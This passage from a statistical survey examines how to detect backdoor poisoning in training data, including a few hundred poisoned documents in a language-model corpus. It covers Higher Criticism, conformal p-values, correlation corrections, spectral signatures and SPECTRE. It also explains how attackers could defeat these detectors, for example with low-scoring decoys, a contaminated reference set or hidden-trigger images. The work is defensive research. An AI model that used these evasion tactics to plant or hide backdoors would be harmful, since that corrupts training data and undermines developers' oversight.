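*Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) shows that better estimators converge to the true mean and spread even when almost half the scores are corrupted. An attacker with a few hundred documents would corrupt a far smaller share.

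Besides convergence, HC needs an error no larger than about 1/√*n*. The possible bias of 1.2*s*/*n* meets that standard only when *s* is no larger than about √*n*. The bias is negligible for 250 documents among 260 million, but for 500 images among 50,000 it could lower HC by up to two standard units.

The assumption of normality is much harder to satisfy. Suppose that 99% of clean documents have scores with a standard deviation of 1, while the other 1%, perhaps source code, have a standard deviation of 2. Out of a million documents, about 236 then score more than 4 overall standard deviations above the mean, while a normal distribution predicts 32. The HC term at that threshold is about 36. HC has detected a small unusual group, but the group is harmless. Changing the estimated mean or spread wouldn't solve this problem, because the shape of the distribution is wrong. Roquain and Verzelen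 provide a test of whether any normal null fits the data, given a limit on the number of corrupted scores. A developer could use it to rule out a bad null before running HC, but would still need to find another null.

### Shuffles, ranks and signs

Donoho and Jin also calibrate HC by shuffling, which doesn't assume a particular shape for the clean distribution. They randomly rearrange each gene's measurements among the patients, which breaks any link between the gene and the disease, then recompute HC, and repeat this a thousand times. The leukaemia p-value rises from 0.00005 to about 0.01, probably in part because statistics from only 38 patients have heavier tails than the normal curve. The lung cancer p-value stays below 0.001.

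Shuffling works here because each gene has measurements from many patients. If each training example has only one score, shuffling the scores doesn't change HC, because HC doesn't depend on their order.

A rank-based version of HC also relies on repeated measurements. Stoepker, Castro and Arias-Castro (2023), in *Sparse Anomaly Detection Across Referentials*, consider *n* subjects with *t* independent measurements each, possibly on different scales. Their test has three steps:

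1. For each measurement, rank all the subjects from 1 to *n*.
2. Average each subject's *t* ranks.
3. Count the averages above each of many cutoffs, compare each count with what random ranks would give, and take the largest excess in standard units.

Random ranks have the same distribution whatever the original measurements were, so simulation gives valid critical values for any *n* and *t*. The loss of power is small. In the limit, the shift has to be 1.023 times as large as the best test would need for normal measurements, and 1.15 times as large for exponential ones. For measurements with very heavy tails, ranks do better than averages of the raw values.

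For training data, the difficulty is getting enough scores for each document. The theorem on power requires the number of scores per document, *t*, to grow faster than log *n*, which is about 14 for a million documents and 19 for 260 million. In simulations, Stoepker and colleagues got results close to the theory with *t* near log *n*, but even that would mean about twenty scores per document for the larger corpus.

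The scores of a clean document must also be independent of one another. Losses from twenty language models wouldn't be, because a text that is hard for one model to predict is usually hard for the others. Clean but difficult documents would rank high on every score and be falsely flagged. Stoepker and colleagues faced a similar problem with a drug manufacturer's quality-control data, where the minimum, average and maximum tablet weights could be highly dependent, so they kept only the average. Twenty independent scores for a document seem hard to obtain.

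Arias-Castro and Wang need only one score per example, but they assume that clean scores are symmetric about zero. They sort the scores by their distance from zero, largest first, and look at the signs. For clean data, each sign is like a coin toss. At each position k, they take the number of plus signs so far, subtract the number of minus signs, and divide by √k. The test statistic is the largest of these values. The test has the same detection boundary as HC with a known normal null.

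In the ten-score example from the first section, the three scores farthest from zero are 2.1, 1.9 and 1.6, all positive, and the next is −1.2. The statistic is 1.7, which comes from the third position. Arias-Castro and Wang also propose a simpler test that counts the plus signs before the first minus. Here the count is three, and clean data produce a count of three or more one time in eight. In their simulations, the simpler test does better when the shifted scores are very rare.

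The sign test is weaker than HC at realistic sizes because it compares the number of high scores with an equally noisy number of low ones. In the million-score example, the largest average excess falls from 4.4 to about 3.0. The symmetry assumption is also doubtful for losses and distances, which often have a long upper tail. That tail would look like poison. Symmetry is a more natural assumption for differences between paired measurements, as in Arias-Castro and Wang's example of patients who take two treatments in turn. Even if the clean scores are symmetric, an attacker could defeat the test by adding one very low-scoring decoy for each high-scoring poisoned example.

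### P-values from a clean reference set

If the developer has a separate set of clean examples, their scores can take the place of a theoretical null. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, analyse this approach, known as conformal inference. With *m* reference examples, the p-value of a suspect example is

(1 + number of reference examples that score at least as high) / (*m* + 1).

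In an example from Dubey and colleagues, a score above all 39 references has a p-value of 1/40. If the suspect example is clean and comes from the same source as the references, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the p-value is valid whatever the shape of the distribution. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) adds that the scoring rule must stay fixed while the analyst scores the references and the suspect examples, and must not adapt to either set, a condition that matters for training data.

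A p-value computed from *m* clean reference documents can't be smaller than 1/(*m* + 1), which is a severe limit when poison is rare. If 250 documents among 260 million are poisoned, and the shift is just large enough for HC+ to detect, most of the evidence lies at p-values around one in a hundred million. Getting p-values that small would require a reference set of roughly a hundred million clean documents.

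The p-values also depend on one another, since they all come from the same reference set. If that set contains few high scores by chance, every suspect example looks more extreme than it should. Bates and colleagues show that the p-values of any two clean examples have a correlation of 1/(*m* + 2). This correlation is small, but its effect accumulates over many examples. When there are three times as many suspect examples as references, Fisher's method at the 5% level gives a false alarm 20.5% of the time. For one reference set in ten, the false alarm rate is above 71.7%. Bates and colleagues derive a corrected threshold for Fisher's method, and *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (2023) uses it to test subsets of the suspect examples.

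Simulation can supply the correction for HC. *Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores* (2023) proves that conformal p-values of clean data have the same joint distribution whatever the score. They behave like draws from an urn that starts with one ball for each of the *m* + 1 possible p-values. Each drawn ball goes back with another of the same kind, so values that have already come up become more likely. To find a critical value, the analyst can draw *m* + *n* uniform random numbers, treat the first *m* as the reference set, compute HC from the conformal p-values of the other *n*, and repeat. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) notes that this kind of sampling is convenient because it works for any data and any score.

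This gives the right false alarm rate but doesn't restore the lost power. The number of reference scores above a cutoff is random, which divides the excess due to poison by about √(1 + *n*/*m*). In the million-score example, the excess of 4.4 becomes 4.2 with ten million reference scores, 3.1 with one million, and 1.3 with 100,000. HC therefore works best with a clean dataset several times larger than the suspect one.

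A similar requirement applies to listing the poisoned examples. Mary and Roquain (2021), in *Semi-supervised multiple testing*, find that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure performs almost as well with an unknown null as with a known one if *m* is at least about *n*/(αk), where α is the acceptable share of false discoveries and k is the number of examples the procedure would find if it knew the null. They also prove that when *m* is much smaller than *n*, no procedure can control false discoveries and match the power of the known-null procedure in every case. HC is most useful when few or none of the poisoned examples are strong enough to list. In that situation k is small, so listing requires the largest reference set.

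Small reference sets are enough for the different problem of testing whether the contaminated share of a batch exceeds a threshold, such as 10%. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) studies this problem. In one simulation with a shift of 4, its best tests have power close to 1 with only 20 reference examples, because contamination that common can be detected even with coarse p-values.

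All these error rates are averages over possible reference sets, but a developer will probably reuse one set many times. Bates and colleagues therefore offer adjusted p-values that are valid for at least 90% of reference sets. With 1,000 references, the adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038, and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046. Adjustments of this size are too large for HC. In the million-score example, the poison raises the number of scores above 3 by only 12%, so increasing the p-values by half would hide the excess.

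### When the reference set is poisoned too

A developer could hold out a random part of the suspect data as the reference set. It would have the right mix of documents, but also the same share of poison. Because the two parts would have the same distribution, a test comparing them would raise an alarm no more often than it would on clean data. If the reference set has half the poison rate of the suspect data, about half the excess of small p-values disappears.

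A separately collected set, such as older or more carefully edited text, might contain less poison, but it would also have a different mix of subjects and styles. As the 1% calculation shows, a tiny difference in the spread of clean scores is enough to cause a false alarm when *n* is a million.

In experiments with ordinary outliers, contamination of the reference set makes tests too cautious. In *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) mixed pictures from other collections into a reference set of small photographs from the standard CIFAR-10 collection. The outliers usually had high scores, which raised the p-values of the images being tested. The table gives averages over six kinds of outlier at an intended false alarm rate of 1% per image. Power is relative to using the contaminated set unchanged.

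| Reference set | False alarms, 1% contaminated | False alarms, 5% contaminated | Relative power, 5% contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used as it is | 0.8% | 0.4% | 1.0 |
| All outliers removed | 1.0% | 0.9% | 2.0 |
| Highest scores removed without checking | 1.7% | 3.6% | 4.2 |
| 50 highest scores checked, outliers removed | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.8 |

Deleting the highest-scoring images without checking them also removes clean images with high scores. The remaining reference scores are then too low, which inflates the test's apparent power and multiplies false alarms. Checking the 50 highest-scoring images by hand works much better. Bashari and colleagues also tried checking 50 images at random and using only the clean ones as references, but this had no power because the smallest possible p-value, about 2%, was too large to reject anything.

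Checking by hand requires someone who can recognise an outlier. If a person can recognise poison on sight, the developer could check the highest-scoring training examples and might not need a global test. If the poison looks innocuous, as in Draganov and colleagues' experiments, neither checking by hand nor the cleaned reference set will help.

Whether contamination reduces power without causing false alarms also depends on the outliers' scores. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) applies conformal tests to searches for new particles. It describes three situations in which false alarms can exceed the intended rate: the contamination is adversarial, the outliers have low scores, or the outliers are used to train the score.

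An attacker could use low-scoring decoys to cause false alarms. If decoys make up 1% of a large reference set, the p-values of high-scoring clean examples become 1% too small. With a million suspect examples, this raises the HC term near the median by about 10. A developer who gets false alarms on every batch may start ignoring them. Restricting HC to p-values below 0.001 would reduce the increase to about 0.3, but would also sacrifice some power against more numerous poisoned examples.

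Dubey and colleagues use different corrections depending on whether contamination of the reference set is unrelated to the scores or depends on them. An attacker who can compute the scores, or approximate them with a similar model, can choose the kind of contamination that does the most damage.

Training the scoring model on the suspect data creates a separate problem, even without an attacker. A model usually has a lower loss on documents it has trained on than on similar new ones, so clean training documents would score lower than clean references. If they scored only 0.05 standard deviations lower, about 206 fewer clean documents in a million would score above 3, which is more than the 157 that the thousand poisoned examples add above that cutoff.

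The model may also have learned the poison. Random tokens remain hard to predict, but a model that has learned to switch to German after a trigger may assign the switch a high probability. Bashari and colleagues found that their detector separated outliers less well as its training data became more contaminated. A scoring model trained on other data avoids both problems if that data is clean.

Detectors that keep updating their reference data are particularly vulnerable to contamination. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) studies detectors that add each accepted example to a bank and compare later examples against it. Once some anomalies enter the bank, the detector accepts others more easily. The paper proposes testing every new example with a frozen scoring model against a frozen clean reserve. This bounds the rate of wrong admissions regardless of what is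 already in the bank, even if an adversary chose the contamination.

Without such a reserve or any labels, a detector loses some power, and the loss depends on the share of contamination that it could mistake for clean data. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* puts the worst-case ceiling at 69% of the ideal detector's power when 5% of the data are contaminated, and its own method reaches 63–67%. A frozen reserve avoids this loss, but it has to match the new data closely, and web text changes over time.

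## When the clean scores are correlated

The calculations so far have treated clean scores as independent. Correlation between the scores can change how much the number of high scores varies by chance. Even a perfectly accurate null distribution doesn't capture this, because it describes only one score at a time.

There are two obvious reasons why the clean scores might be correlated. The first is that one trained model usually produces all of them. If that model is slightly worse than expected at predicting text in general, every document gets a slightly higher loss. If it has learned little chemistry, chemistry papers get a slightly higher loss. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) measures such correlations between every pair of examples by randomly changing the model's weights, as Keenan and colleagues do.

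The second reason is that web data contain many copies and near-copies of the same text, which get almost the same score. If every clean document appeared ten times, each HC term would vary √10 (about 3.2) times as much as the formula assumes. Developers can delete exact copies, but pages that share a template or quote the same passage are harder to remove.

### A factor that affects every score

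In the simplest case, a single random quantity, the common factor, raises or lowers all the scores together. Suppose a million clean scores each have a standard normal distribution, and any two have a correlation of 0.0001. When the factor is one standard deviation above its mean, it raises every score by √0.0001, or 0.01. About 540 more clean examples than expected then score above 2. For independent scores, the standard deviation of that count is 149, so the HC term at this threshold rises by 540/149, or about 3.6.

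The table shows the effect at other cutoffs, next to the average excess from a thousand poisoned examples with a shift of 2. These figures are direct calculations, not results from the literature.

| Cutoff | Excess due to poison | Change from one standard deviation of the factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 0.2 |

Because the search covers every cutoff from 0 upwards, this tiny correlation would push HC above the critical value of about 3.4 in at least a third of clean datasets. A negative factor hides poison instead. The effect grows as √*n*, so with 260 million documents the same correlation would move the term by 58 at a cutoff of 2 and by 3.8 at a cutoff of 4.

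The factor moves every score by the same amount, so subtracting the average score removes it. The poison raises the average by only 0.002, and subtracting that reduces the poison's largest excess by about 0.1. The estimated null distributions in the previous section already include this step. A clean reference set also works if the same model scores both sets, because the factor then moves both sets of scores equally.

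Kotekal and Gao (2021), in *Minimax rates for sparse signal detection under correlation*, derive how large a shift the best possible test needs in exactly this model. When the number of poisoned examples, *s*, is below √*n*, the squared shift needed is proportional to (1 − γ) log(1 + *n*/*s*²), where γ is the correlation between any two scores. A common factor therefore never makes rare poison harder to detect in principle, and a strong one makes it easier. At γ = 1 the clean scores are all identical, so any example that differs from the rest must be poisoned. Correlation hurts the best test only when nearly every example is poisoned.

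Another defence is to use two-sided p-values, which treat very low and very high scores as equally suspicious. Sun (2026), in *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not*, shows that a small common shift hardly affects them, since it adds about as many extreme scores at one end as it removes at the other. In the million-score example, even two standard deviations of the factor would change the two-sided term at a cutoff of 2 by less than 0.2. But counting both ends doubles the number of extreme clean scores, which reduces the poison's largest excess from 4.4 to about 3.1.

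Two-sided p-values are also sensitive to other patterns of correlation. Mixed positive and negative correlations can leave the average score unchanged but make the scores more or less spread out than a normal distribution. Sun's formulas imply that a root-mean-square correlation of only 0.01 would typically change the two-sided term at a cutoff of 3 by 3.6. Rescaling the scores by their observed spread would remove most of this effect.

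Sun mainly studies lists of discoveries rather than global tests. In simulations with 10,000 tests, a tenth of them real effects, correlations with a root-mean-square size of 0.1 left the average share of false discoveries almost unchanged. But the share varied much more between datasets, with a standard deviation of 58% of the nominal value, compared with 13% for independent scores, so a developer with one dataset can't rely on the average.

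### A factor that affects an unknown group

Subtracting the average doesn't help when a factor affects only some of the examples. Suppose a thousand harmless documents come from one website, and the scoring model predicts that site's style badly, which raises their scores by 2. The overall average rises by only 0.002, so after subtraction these documents still produce almost the same excess as the thousand poisoned examples, about 4.3 standard units. HC can't distinguish the two cases.

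If the developer knew which documents belonged to the group, subtracting the group's average score would solve the problem. But poisoned documents made from one template also form a group, and subtracting their average would erase the evidence that they are poisoned. Kotekal and Gao's paper also covers scores that fall into several equal groups, each with its own factor, and finds that this grouping fundamentally changes the detection problem.

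### When only nearby scores are correlated

Many statistical models arrange the scores in a sequence and let the correlation fade with distance. Hall and Jin (2008) note in *Properties of Higher Criticism Under Strong Dependence* that short-range dependence of this kind doesn't change HC's main properties. In simulations from their later work on HC, with 1,000 scores, the value that HC exceeded on 10% of clean datasets stayed between 2.7 and 3.1 as the correlation between neighbours ranged from −0.45 to 0.45.

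Qiu (2025), in *Asymptotics of higher criticism via Gaussian approximation*, proves a more precise result for normal scores whose dependence decays exponentially fast. On clean data, HC has the same limiting distribution for these scores as for independent ones. The proof requires HC to ignore the largest and smallest p-values. Large p-values matter because correlation affects HC less at extreme cutoffs than at moderate ones, as in the table above. This is because two extreme scores are much less likely to occur together than two moderately high ones.

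Qiu's theorem offers little direct help with a real dataset. The smallest p-value it covers is (log *n*)^c/*n*, with c above 8. This is greater than 1 for a million scores, and also for 260 million, so there are no p-values left to search. These conditions may be stricter than necessary, since Qiu doesn't try to optimise the error bound. The theorem also doesn't cover a common factor, because the correlations it produces never fade.

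The situation changes when the range of the correlation grows with the dataset. In Hall and Jin's 2008 model, the scores form a sequence of standard normals, and two scores k places apart have correlation 1 − (k/L)^α, or zero once k exceeds L, where L = *n*^κ and κ is between 0 and 1. Scores much closer together than L are nearly equal, so they tend to cross any cutoff together. HC then behaves as if each block of L scores were one independent observation repeated L times.

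With a million scores and κ = 0.2, there are about 63,000 blocks of L = 16 scores each, and the critical value has to rise by a factor of roughly √L, or 4. Hall and Jin's simulations at κ = 0.2 broadly support this scaling. As *n* grew from about a thousand to a million, the average HC on clean data, divided by √L, fell only from 1.03 to 0.78.

The higher critical value makes poison harder to detect. For 250 poisoned examples in a million, β is 0.6, and HC's detection boundary for independent scores is r = 0.10. At κ = 0.2, the boundary is 0.20 by Hall and Jin's theorem, so the required shift rises from 1.7 to 2.4. The theorem holds for any arrangement of the poisoned examples that doesn't depend on the clean scores.

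Correlation hurts the max test less than HC, because repeating a high value sixteen times does not raise the maximum. The max test's boundary is the same as for independent scores, provided that the correlation between distant scores tends to zero. Here the boundary is r = 0.135, or a shift of 1.9, so the max test becomes better than HC.

A third test looks for an unusually large jump between neighbouring scores. Strongly correlated neighbours are nearly equal when both are clean, so even a small jump can reveal poison. If the correlation falls linearly to zero over 1,000 places in a sequence of a million, the test can in theory detect a shift as small as 0.24, even with a single poisoned example. If the correlation reaches zero over 16 places instead, the smallest detectable shift is 1.9, about the same as for the max test. The analyst also has to know how similar neighbouring clean scores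 should be.

Hall and Jin had astronomical images in mind, where neighbouring pixels share much of their noise. Documents have no natural order, but near-copies could act as neighbours. Souly and colleagues created one of their backdoors by altering existing documents, and a developer who had an older copy of such a document could compare the scores of the two versions. An unusual change in score would be suspicious even if the new score was unremarkable.

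### Innovated Higher Criticism

The comparison of neighbours works because one score helps to predict another. Hall and Jin (2010), in *Innovated Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Signals in Correlated Noise*, extend this idea to more general correlations. Their test requires the covariance matrix Σ, which lists the covariance of every pair of clean scores. It has three steps:

1. Multiply the scores by a matrix U that makes the clean scores independent. (U is the inverse of the Cholesky factor of Σ, so UΣU′ is the identity matrix.) This replaces each score by the part that earlier scores don't predict, divided by its standard deviation.
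2. Combine neighbouring values. The first step spreads the effect of each poisoned example over a small cluster, and a second matrix multiplication gathers most of that effect back into a single value.
3. Apply HC to the results, with a critical value that allows for the slight correlation introduced by the second step.

The first step strengthens the signal. The unpredictable part of a score has a smaller variance than the whole score, so a shift of the same size stands out more. For two scores with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, the part of the second that the first doesn't predict has a standard deviation of 0.6. If only the second example is poisoned, a shift of 2 standard deviations in its score becomes a shift of 3.3.

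Correlation lowers the detection boundary more when each score is easier to predict from all the others. If a fraction v of a score's variance can't be predicted from the others, the required r is v times the boundary for independent scores. Here 1/v is the score's diagonal entry in the inverse of Σ. Hall and Jin prove this for correlations that depend only on distance and fade fast enough as it grows. When v differs between examples, its smallest and largest values give lower and upper bounds on the boundary.

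Correlation therefore makes detection easier for an analyst who knows it exactly. If each score has a correlation of 0.4 with its two neighbours and none with the rest, v is 0.6, which reduces the required shift by 23%. Hall and Jin simulated this case with 1,000 scores, about 32 of them shifted. At the best critical value for each test, the false alarm and miss rates added up to 14% for ordinary HC and 0.5% for the innovated version.

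This advantage depends on the poisoned examples being in random positions. If neighbouring examples are poisoned together, the shift in one helps predict the shift in the next, and subtracting the prediction removes part of the signal. In the two-score example, if both shifts are 2, the transformed second shift is only 0.7.

### Why the covariance is rarely known

A million scores have about 500 billion pairwise correlations, but running one model once gives only one score per document. Geneticists can often calculate a covariance from known patterns of inheritance, but nothing comparable exists for web text.

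Hall and Jin discuss estimating the covariance of a time series from a longer record. For 250 poisoned scores in a million, their condition requires a record much longer than 250 million observations. Even then, the method works only because the correlation follows the same pattern throughout the series, so each part of the record tells us about the rest.

Without such a pattern, the requirements are stricter. *Global Testing of Gaussian Means by Combining Marginal and Conditional Evidence* (Ghosh, Dobriban and Sarkar, 2026) proposes a test that examines each score by itself and again after subtracting the value predicted from the other scores, then applies a Bonferroni correction. Its false alarm rate is valid at any sample size, even with an estimated covariance, but the estimate has to come from an independent sample with at least as many observations as there are scores. For a million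 documents, this would mean at least a million independent sets of clean scores for the same documents, perhaps from a million separately trained models.

A more realistic assumption is that a few factors cause most of the correlation. Ghosh and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Asymptotic Bayes Optimality of Sparse Multiple Testing Procedures under One-Factor Dependence*, analyse how well an analyst can identify the shifted scores when the covariance is known and a single factor affects all the scores, possibly to different degrees. When the factor affects all the scores equally, the best procedure makes fewer errors, weighted by severity, than is possible with independent scores. In the limit of many scores, observing the factor directly would bring no further improvement, because the scores already reveal its value.

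Bai and Jeng (2025), in *Enhancing Signal Proportion Estimation Through Leveraging Arbitrary Covariance Structures*, remove several leading factors before estimating the share of scores that are shifted. They also show that leaving the factors in can raise the r needed for estimation. At β = 0.7, the estimator they start from needs r above 0.4 when the scores are independent. It needs r above 0.7 if the average absolute correlation is *n*^(−0.7), or 0.00006 for a million scores. That is the same r needed to produce a mostly correct list of the shifted scores.

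A developer could estimate factors by scoring the same documents with several models, or by perturbing one model's weights as in *The Loss Kernel*. Either method may miss the correlations that matter for the test. Both also use the suspect documents, so a group of similar poisoned documents could create its own factor, which the correction would then remove.

### Tests that tolerate correlation

Generalised Higher Criticism uses the covariance only to correct the false alarm rate. *An Omnibus Test for Detecting Multiple Phenotype Associations* explains that the method leaves the scores unchanged and replaces the denominator of each HC term with the count's standard deviation under the known correlations. If correlation makes a count vary more, the count must therefore exceed its expected value by more to raise an alarm. *Powerful gene set analysis in GWAS with the Generalized Berk-Jones statistic*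 similarly adapts the Berk–Jones test to correlated scores.

For the million scores with a common factor, a one-sided version of this correction reduces the poison's excess from 3.2 to 0.9 at a cutoff of 2, but only from 4.0 to 3.9 at a cutoff of 4. The excess then peaks at about 4.0, near a cutoff of 3.8. Subtracting the average leaves a slightly larger excess, 4.3, because it removes the factor instead of allowing for it. If the covariance is wrong, the corrected test's guarantee no longer holds.

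The Cauchy combination test (Liu and Xie, 2018) doesn't require the covariance. It converts each p-value p to tan(π(1/2 − p)) and takes a weighted average. For a clean example, each transformed value follows the standard Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that the equally weighted average of independent values has the same distribution as each one. The average of identical copies also has this distribution, so the critical value is the same at both extremes of dependence, 6.3 at the 5% level.

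For intermediate correlations, the guarantee is approximate. Liu and Xie prove that the tail of the statistic is close to a Cauchy tail under arbitrary correlations, and they report that the resulting p-values are most accurate when very small. *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (2020) notes that the theorem assumes each pair of underlying test statistics is jointly normal. In *The Cauchy Combination Test under Arbitrary Dependence Structures* (2021), Long, Li and colleagues relax the assumptions and show that six common families of dependence satisfy the weaker versions. In the common-factor example, one standard deviation of the factor adds only about 0.25 to the statistic, whose critical value is 6.3.

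The drawback of the Cauchy test is lower power against moderately rare poison. The smallest p-values dominate the Cauchy average, so the test should behave much like the max test. Liu and Xie prove that the Cauchy test is optimal only when the shifted scores are very rare. Long and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, it is at least as powerful as the max test when the number of p-values is large.

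The max test has the simplest guarantee. If each p-value is valid, the probability that any of *n* clean examples has a p-value below 0.05/*n* is at most 5%, however the scores are correlated. For independent scores, HC+ clearly beat the max test with a thousand poisoned examples in a million, but the two needed the same shift to detect 250 poisoned documents among 260 million. At that scale, a developer who can't model the correlations loses almost nothing by using the max test instead of HC.

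## When the poisoned examples resemble one another

Poisoned examples can be correlated too. An attacker who plants a backdoor usually puts the same trigger in every poisoned example. In image classification, the attacker usually also gives them all the same target label, which is the wrong answer the trigger is meant to produce. If one of these examples has an unusually high score, the others probably do too. The rare-weak model, however, assumes that their scores vary independently.

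### A thousand copies of one score

This dependence can't change HC's false alarm rate, because false alarms occur only on data without poison, but it does change HC's power. In the million-score example, the thousand poisoned scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. Suppose instead that the attacker inserts a thousand copies of one document, which all receive the same score T, drawn once from that distribution.

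All thousand scores then lie above a cutoff just below T. If a clean example scores above T with probability p, the excess at that cutoff is 1,000 × (1 − p) / √(1,000,000 × p(1 − p)) standard deviations, which simplifies to √((1 − p)/p).

| Shared score T | Excess in standard units | Chance of a lower T |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 16% |
| 1.4 | 3.4 | 27% |
| 2 | 6.6 | 50% |
| 3 | 27 | 84% |

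The 5% critical value of HC+ is about 3.4, so the test succeeds when T is above 1.4 and usually fails when T is lower. With random variation in the clean scores taken into account, HC+ detects the copies about 75% of the time. It detects a thousand independent draws more than 95% of the time, if the calculation combines the evidence from several cutoffs.

A shared draw can make poison easier to detect when the shift is small. At a shift of 1, HC+ detects the copies about 40% of the time but independent poison less than 20% of the time, because the single draw is sometimes high by luck. At larger shifts, the copies are harder to detect than independent poison, and detecting them 95% of the time requires a shift of about 3.

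Real poisoned examples probably fall between these extremes. *Detection of correlations* (Arias-Castro, Bubeck and Lugosi, 2011) describes such cases by splitting each poisoned score into two parts. If any two poisoned scores have correlation ρ, each is the sum of a shared random part with variance ρ and a part of its own with variance 1 − ρ. Once the shared part is fixed, the scores are independent, but their average shift depends on its value. With ρ = 0.25, that shift varies between attacks with a standard deviation of 0.5.

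HC also does not use the most suspicious feature of the copies, their equal scores. Suppose the scores all fall within 0.01 of one another near zero, where HC cannot detect them. An interval of that width contains about 4,000 clean scores, with a standard deviation of 63, so a thousand copies would raise the count by about 16 standard deviations, which a simple histogram would show.

This works only for scores that nearly coincide. *Detection of correlations* considers a hidden group of *s* correlated scores with no average shift. When *s*²/*n* is small, as it is for 250 documents among 260 million (0.0002), detection is possible only if their correlation ρ is very close to 1.

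### When a shared direction becomes visible

A single score also doesn't show how an example is unusual, since two internal representations can be equally far from the average but in opposite directions. Poisoned examples with the same trigger are likely to be displaced in the same direction.

Suppose clean representations have *d* independent standard normal coordinates, and poisoning adds the same vector Δ to a fraction ε of the representations. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, calculate that this adds ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ to the covariance matrix. The variance along Δ therefore rises from 1 to 1 + ℓ, where ℓ = ε(1 − ε)|Δ|², and stays 1 in every perpendicular direction. The largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix is the variance in the direction where the data vary most, so a large enough ℓ should raise it noticeably.

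The obstacle is sampling noise. Random matrix theory gives the threshold in three steps, with γ = *d*/*n*:

1. In a large clean sample, the largest eigenvalue is about (1 + √γ)² rather than 1, because some direction always varies more than average by chance.
2. An eigenvalue λ caused by the poison must satisfy λ = (1 + ℓ)(1 + γg(λ)), where g(λ) is the average of t/(λ − t) over the noise eigenvalues t. The solution has g(λ) = 1/ℓ, which gives λ = (1 + ℓ)(1 + γ/ℓ).
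3. For any λ above the noise, g(λ) is less than 1/√γ. A solution therefore exists only if ℓ exceeds √γ.

When poison is rare, the condition is that ε|Δ|² must exceed √(*d*/*n*).

With 50 poisoned images among 5,000 with the same label, and representations with 512 coordinates, √(*d*/*n*) is 0.32 and ε is 0.01, so |Δ| must exceed 5.7. A clean image typically lies 22.6 from the average, and a shift of 5.7 raises this only to 23.3. The squared distance rises by just one standard deviation. If the analyst used squared distance as the score, HC's largest average excess would be about 0.7, far too little to raise an alarm.

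The next table compares the shift at which the poison becomes visible in the largest eigenvalue with the shift at which HC+ on squared distances reaches 80% power. The rows for documents assume 4,096 coordinates.

| Poisoned examples | Largest eigenvalue | HC+ on distances |
|---|---|---|
| 50 of 5,000 images | 6 | 9 |
| 250 of 12 million documents | 30 | 17 |
| 250 of 260 million documents | 64 | 19 |

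The eigenvalue test is better for the images and much worse for the documents. Its condition is equivalent to |Δ|² > √(*dn*)/*s*, so with a fixed number of poisoned examples the required shift grows as *n*^(1/4), whereas HC's barely grows. The two methods perform about equally well when *s* is roughly a quarter of √*n*. Similarity therefore helps most when the developer can divide the data into small groups, one of which contains all the poison. Image labels provide such groups, but a developer with web text would have to group documents by something like source or date.

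### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues used the shared direction to remove poison from image datasets. Their method, called spectral signatures, has four steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data and collect its representations of all images with the same label.
2. Subtract the average representation and find the direction in which the rest vary most.
3. Score each image by its squared displacement along that direction.
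4. Delete the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times as many as the assumed maximum number of poisoned ones, and retrain the network.

The method always deletes some images, whether or not any are poisoned, so it has no false alarm rate and isn't a global test. Its scores are guaranteed to separate clean from poisoned images almost completely if the variance of each group's representations is at most σ² in every direction and |Δ|² is at least 6σ²/ε. With 1% poison, that means a shift of 24σ, whereas detection through a visible eigenvalue needs only 5.7σ. The finite-sample version of this guarantee requires *n* to be of the order of *d* log *n*/ε, which is more than 400,000 images in this example unless the unstated constant is small.

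In practice, the method worked well with far fewer images. Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled images with a trigger to one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, which have 5,000 training images each. The method removed every poisoned image in nine of their 16 main experiments. In the worst case it left 57 of 250, but after retraining the trigger worked on only 2% of test images, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without poisoned images. The lengths of the representations overlapped too much to separate poisoned images from clean ones, as the calculation with squared distances suggests.

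Other researchers soon found attacks that defeated the method. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested it on poisoned images whose representations overlapped with those of clean ones, which made Δ too small to meet the threshold. Of the 800 images, 100 were poisoned. The method flagged 135 images, but in most of the category pairs tested it caught none of the poisoned ones, and in one pair it caught about half.

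*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) reports that spectral signatures can fail even against an ordinary one-pixel trigger. With 500 poisoned images, the method cut the attack's success rate from 94% to 0.4%. With 125, the success rate rose from 63% to 83% because the method deleted clean images and left the poisoned ones in. Tran and colleagues had usually stopped attacks that used 250 poisoned images, but in *SPECTRE*, where the attack made the model classify trucks as deer, the success rate with 250 was still 88% after the defense.

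### SPECTRE

Hayase and colleagues traced these failures to clean representations varying more in some directions than in others. Representations of deer images, for example, may vary a lot with background and pose but only slightly in the direction of the trigger. The direction of greatest variance then reflects the backgrounds, and the poisoned images don't stand out along it.

Their defence, SPECTRE, rescales the data so that clean images vary equally in every direction, a step called whitening. After that, the eigenvalue threshold above applies approximately, with Δ measured in clean standard deviations. The full procedure has four steps:

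1. Reduce each representation to its *k* most variable directions.
2. Estimate the mean and covariance of the clean images with a robust method, which limits the influence of a small corrupted fraction.
3. Whiten all the images with these estimates.
4. Score each image by its squared length, with extra weight on directions that still have unusually high variance, and delete the highest scorers.

The weights in the last step are a compromise between using only the top direction, which works best for a single weak cluster, and using all directions equally.

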